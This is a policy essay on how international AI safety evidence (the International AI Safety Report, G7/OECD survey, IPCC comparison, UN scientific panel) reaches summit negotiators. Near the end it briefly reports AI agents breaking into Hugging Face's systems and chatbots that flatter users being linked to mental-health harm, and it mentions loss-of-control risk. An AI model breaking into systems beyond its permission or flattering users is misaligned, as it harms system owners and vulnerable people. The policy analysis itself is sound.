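The danger does not necessarily grow by the same factor. METR's measure covers mainly software, and an agent that can do a task eight times as long may still fail against an alert security team. In biology, models beat experts on written tests well before the laboratory trial, yet in the trial they did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work. The trend may also slow. The measurements need revision too. In March 2026, a month after the 2026 edition came out, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its results.

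### The evidence cut-off

Every large report needs a cut-off date for evidence. Reviewers can't comment sensibly on a text that changes every day, and a report with dozens of writers and national nominees takes weeks to check, edit and publish.

The writers finished the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 5 December 2024, and it came out on 29 January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one abstract reasoning test, it scored at a level that many experts, including Bengio by his own account, had thought out of reach.

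In a note at the front of the report, its chair explained that o3's results suggested that progress might stay fast or accelerate, partly because models could do better by using more computing power on each problem. He also warned readers to bear in mind, when considering the risk assessments, that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written".

Bengio's note was honest and useful. It listed risks that the results might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control, but he could not say how far any assessment should change, so readers had to judge that themselves. OpenAI had shared test scores, but nobody outside the company knew how o3 performed in real use. Delegates preparing for Paris therefore had a detailed assessment of slightly older models and a page of warnings about o3.

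The note also suggests why jointly written papers are hard to update quickly. Bengio could respond within weeks in his own name, but to revise the risk chapters he would have had to bring back the writers and probably the reviewers, and might have missed the summit.

### The two Key Updates

In October 2025, the team released its first Key Update to shorten the wait between annual editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, came out the same day and explained that a single annual report could not capture the pace of change. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) dates the release to 15 October.

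The first Key Update covered AI's capabilities and what they meant for risk. Its eighteen writers concentrated on subjects with substantial new evidence rather than revising the whole report. They described how "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had improved at mathematics, coding and science. In August 2025 the best models correctly answered about 26 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, up from less than 5 per cent for models from early 2024.

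The second key update followed on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). It covered safeguards and how researchers, companies and governments manage risk. In his foreword, published by the UK government, Bengio wrote that techniques for training safer models and monitoring their output had improved, but that it was often uncertain how well they prevented harm. The number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, according to the AAP press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

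There seems to have been no third Key Update, as an Australian government page last revised on 1 June 2026 still referred to "2 key updates". By then METR had reached the limit of its test and a model had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, so there was at least as much to report as in the previous autumn.

The updates came out sooner than a full edition would have, but still not very quickly. The first appeared ten months after the cut-off for the report it supplemented, and in that time the time horizon would grow about sixfold at the faster rate.

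### Do faster updates reach negotiators in time?

The two Key Updates came out about eighteen and twelve weeks before the New Delhi summit, and the 2026 edition came out less than two weeks before. Officials who worked on the declaration could have read both updates before the text was nearly final on 10 February, yet the declaration does not mention risk. Late evidence therefore cannot be the main explanation.

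Recent evidence probably matters less for a general declaration than for a specific commitment. Governments can use a year-old report to agree that AI's capabilities are "not fully understood", and the statement will still be true at the next summit. But a threshold for severe risk, such as those that ministers hoped to propose after Seoul, can go out of date within months. If officials had set one for cyberattacks in late 2025, assuming that models could not complete an attack alone, they would have had to reconsider it by April.

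Papers also go out of date during negotiations. If ministries spend four months on a text, the systems described in their original evidence will have half the time horizon of those available when they finish. Updating the evidence helps only if someone is willing to reopen the wording, and a host that has just settled a dispute between two delegations has little reason to do so.

The fastest official evidence currently comes from individual institutes. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. But AISI belongs to one government, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret to prevent misuse. A delegation that doubts the results can't repeat the tests, and no panel of national nominees has reviewed the results.

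## Do other ways of preparing shared evidence work better?

The climate panel's method, in which governments approve summaries line by line, has informed the most substantial agreements, but it takes years. The quickest alternative, an OECD survey for the G7, took less than four months and mostly recorded what governments already thought.

| Method | Who controls the text | Time taken | What followed |
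|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report for the G7, 2023 | OECD staff, working from governments' answers to a questionnaire | Under four months | A voluntary code of conduct for AI developers |
| Climate panel (IPCC), since 1988 | Scientists write the report; governments approve its summary | About six years per report | The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement |
| Stern Review, 2006 | One government's economists | Fifteen months | No agreement that clearly resulted from it |
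| UN panel on AI, since 2025 | Forty experts | A few months for a preliminary report | A global discussion, with another due in May 2027 |

### A survey for the G7

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders began talks called the Hiroshima AI Process and asked for an early review of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI. The OECD sent the members a questionnaire, and its secretariat wrote up the answers in July and August. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* came out on 7 September, with a warning that the results were a "snapshot in time" from the first half of the year.

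At Bletchley the host chose which risks to describe, but the questionnaire let every member name its own priorities, so none could complain that Japan had picked them. A questionnaire to governments mainly collects opinions about AI, though, and in early 2023 governments knew little more about the newest models than anyone else outside the companies building them.

The G7 digital and technology ministers (2023) endorsed the report the day it came out. They wrote that the risks and opportunities in it were a basis for their "common understanding, position, and future action". In the same statement they listed ten possible principles for developers of advanced AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a finished code of conduct with eleven principles.

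Most of the code comes from sources other than the OECD report. In July, while the OECD was still compiling that report, the Biden administration published voluntary promises by AI companies in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The ministers' list repeats several of these promises almost word for word, including public reports on models' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and safeguards against "insider threats".

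The final code, which Japan has put online in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, matches even more closely. Both texts say developers should test whether models lower the barriers to making weapons, help with hacking or can "self-replicate". Both add that hacking capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". The G7 extended the list to nuclear weapons and to models that train other models.

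The White House had also announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code. The Americans therefore had a text and a plan before the OECD finished its survey. Inflection, one of the companies that had made the July promises, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on" them. This agrees with what Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan said about the code's origin.

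The survey is more likely to have influenced what the G7 added. The ministers reported that members' key concerns included disinformation and intellectual property, and the American document mentions neither disinformation nor copyright. Under the code, developers should consider disinformation when they test a model and are encouraged to respect copyright. The copyright passage is in the eleventh action, on data quality, personal data and intellectual property, which is the only action missing from the ministers' list of ten. The ministers had promised in September to keep considering copyright and data protection.

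The survey probably informed the code, but it is hard to say that it changed anything. A government that told the OECD in July that copyright mattered would surely have raised it in the negotiations anyway. The OECD claims only that the report "helped inform and structure discussions". Structuring discussions is still useful, because negotiators who can see where seven governments' concerns overlap don't have to spend the first month finding out.

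The report also has a formal status that the Bletchley paper never had. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) list it in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as one of four elements of the policy framework that G7 ministers endorsed that December, along with the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects. They describe its role as background analysis.

The code had some influence of its own. In 2024, members of the European Parliament who had helped draft the EU's AI Act told CSIS that the code had directly inspired some sections, according to its paper *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*. American, Japanese and EU officials also said the G7's work had helped them write rules. But CSIS thought the code's principles were too vague for developers to implement without more detail. Japan's government paid for the CSIS paper and had an interest in the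 code's success, so the praise counts for less than the criticism. Brookings noted that the G7 leaders' texts from their 2026 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review what scientists know about climate change, its effects and possible responses. Its main product is the Assessment Report. Bommasani describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

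1. Governments help to decide what the report will cover.
2. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists then selects the authors for their expertise, with a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions and sexes.
3. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit climate change. They meet repeatedly and settle disagreements by argument instead of voting.
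4. Where they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and may set out competing interpretations.
5. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts in several rounds.
6. Governments go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that would misrepresent the science.

Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report line by line, as they do climate summaries. A government that has approved every line of a summary would find it hard to call it one-sided later, and Bommasani reports that governments are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate negotiations. He quotes other researchers as saying that this gives the summary a "perceived binding force". Negotiators can then argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

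This process is slow. Bommasani says the panel reports every five years, but he also counts six reports in 37 years, which is closer to one every six years. If an AI panel had started work on that timetable when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, its first report would be due in late 2028. The main reason is that the authors need years to write and revise thousands of pages. The meetings for line-by-line approval usually last only a week or two. An AI panel could in principle write a much shorter report every year and ask governments to approve a ten-page summary of it.

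Governments could still remove true statements, because the scientists' veto is much better at keeping false sentences out than at keeping true ones in. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut from the summary on limiting climate change graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would be used against them in the treaty talks. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

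Bommasani also reports the criticism that authors who want consensus tend to concentrate on expected outcomes they have numbers for, and may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about those extreme possibilities, so loss of control would be the hardest subject to get through such a procedure. The Bletchley negotiators showed this when they deleted the claim that AI might seek influence.

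The climate panel's reports preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Bommasani treats the reports and the treaties as closely linked. They probably were, since the panel was set up partly to inform a future convention, but the treaties also took decades of bargaining. Agreement on the science did not settle policy, and the United States helped approve the summaries but never ratified Kyoto.

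### A consensus process run by scientists

Bommasani proposed in 2025 that AI researchers build a comparable process themselves at NeurIPS, the field's leading annual conference. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He thinks no other body could bring so many AI scientists together and speak for them with the same authority, and that the AI summits are too influenced by geopolitics to fill that role.

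He suggests starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could appoint a standing working group that meets through the year and presents its conclusions at the conference. It could also create a track for papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict, and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys before and after to see whether anyone changed their mind.

Bommasani chose two example questions that depend more on expertise than on ideology. One is which tests of AI models are good enough to use in law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use tests "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed which tests those are. The other is where to set the threshold at which a rule applies. An order by President Biden set it at 10^26 operations of computing power used in training. Some researchers think such thresholds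 work if governments design them well, some consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

The second example fits the summits well. If scientists had already agreed on what makes a good threshold, officials would have had a starting point for the proposals they tried to prepare between Seoul and Paris.

The most obvious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC existed, and that people who disagree about the biggest questions can still agree on how to reduce uncertainty, for example by building better ways to measure what models do. This reply is persuasive for tests and thresholds, but less so for loss of control,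 where researchers also dispute what would count as evidence.

Bommasani answers the possible objection that a scientific conference should stay out of policy by pointing out that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. He deals only briefly with a more serious problem, the conference's dependence on the AI industry for money, attendees and some of its leadership. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this as it handles conflicts of interest among reviewers. But a large share of the field works for companies that any threshold would affect, so people with conflicts could not simply step aside, as a reviewer can from a single paper.

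Governments would also have no part in the process. That protects the scientists from diplomats, but it loses the main benefit of line-by-line approval, because a conference's conclusions would not bind any minister.

### One government's review

The Stern Review shows what a single government can do with more time and a narrower question than the UK had in 2023. Gordon Brown, then the British finance minister, commissioned it in July 2005 from Nicholas Stern, a government economist. It came out on 30 October 2006, a week before a UN climate conference opened in Nairobi.

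Stern estimated that doing nothing about climate change would eventually cost the equivalent of at least 5 per cent of the world's income every year, and perhaps 20 per cent, while preventing the worst effects would cost about 1 per cent. Unlike the 2023 discussion paper, his review also recommended policies, including a price on carbon.

The Stern Review had two memorable headline figures, but they were easy to attack. The economist William Nordhaus objected that they depended on Stern's decision to weight the welfare of future generations almost equally with that of people alive today. With a more conventional assumption, much of the case for large immediate emissions cuts disappears. An intergovernmental panel would have struggled to agree on either figure.

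The Stern Review's effect on negotiations is hard to isolate. Governments agreed in Bali in December 2007 to negotiate a new climate deal, but the IPCC had also published a major assessment that year. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they failed to conclude a binding treaty. The British parliament passed a Climate Change Act in 2008, but campaigners had been pressing for one since before the review was published. The review gave people who already wanted action an economic argument, and a summit host can use a pre-summit evidence paper in the same way.

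### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 with a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Its forty members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

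The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) announced in a press release that the panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The scope is much wider than that of the 2026 AI Safety Report. Brookings lists seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety.

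The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It attributes the divide between countries to a lack of influence over how AI develops as well as a lack of access to it, so cheap access to a chatbot would solve only part of the problem. The panel also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

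The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. But at the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A government that dislikes this message may find it hard to separate from the science, since both were presented at the same event.

Five days later, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the panel presented the report. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society, which gave the panel a far larger official audience than any AI summit has had. But governments had only five days with the report, even less time than delegates had before Bletchley, and they had no draft declaration to improve. The two-day meeting consisted largely of statements and proposals,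 such as a child safety pledge that Guterres proposed. A White House adviser spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

Before the meeting, the UN consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop, use and govern AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The difference is unsurprising because most UN members are developing countries, few of which have an AI industry to regulate. This helps explain the New Delhi declaration, which India wrote for governments rather than for the researchers and campaigners who worry most about risk. Even a good paper on the dangers of frontier AI would not address the first priority of many delegations.

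### Is the panel independent?

At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the panel "fully independent". A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues disputed this in a Tech Policy Press article, "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence". This charge is narrower than saying that somebody interfered with the panel.

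The panel could answer the objection by disclosing its members' financial interests, who paid for the work and who saw the drafts. The IPCC has a published policy on conflicts of interest and requires experts to declare them at the start. In 2010, when it was 22 years old, it also had an outside body, the InterAcademy Council, review its entire process. A panel that produced its first report within months of forming has had little time for anything similar, but it also has less of a reputation to rely on.

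The panel may find it hard to assess governments' policies impartially, because it will need those governments' goodwill to continue beyond its current mandate. According to Brookings, that mandate lasts only three years, and the General Assembly has so far authorised just one more session of the dialogue.

### Did the reports help debates to converge?

AI policy specialists at a meeting on 23 July 2026 made the most direct claim that these reports have influence. Brookings reported that they saw different international forums converging on the same risks, "in part due to the major reports". They named the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, which both cover disruption to jobs, biological risks and effects on people's autonomy.

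This is weak evidence. The meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many people held this view or whether any of them had worked on the reports. AI governance researchers are also more likely than most officials to have read such reports and to think they matter. Bengio chairs both reports, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. The forums also had other reasons to discuss the same risks that month, when agents run by OpenAI had just broken into Hugging Face's systems.

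Even if the participants were right about which risks people discuss, countries agreed much less on what to do. That same summer, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, while 29 signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

Two other remarks from the meeting are more useful because readers can check them against a text. Participants said that the International AI Safety Report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. According to the summary, the reporting rules in SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, draw partly on the same report. Both examples are domestic laws, so the reports may have more influence within countries than at summits.

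Participants doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September. The International AI Safety Report would be an awkward common basis for it. Chinese law apparently uses the report's categories, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. A factual record of particular incidents might be easier to share, since neither government would have to endorse a general account of how dangerous AI is.
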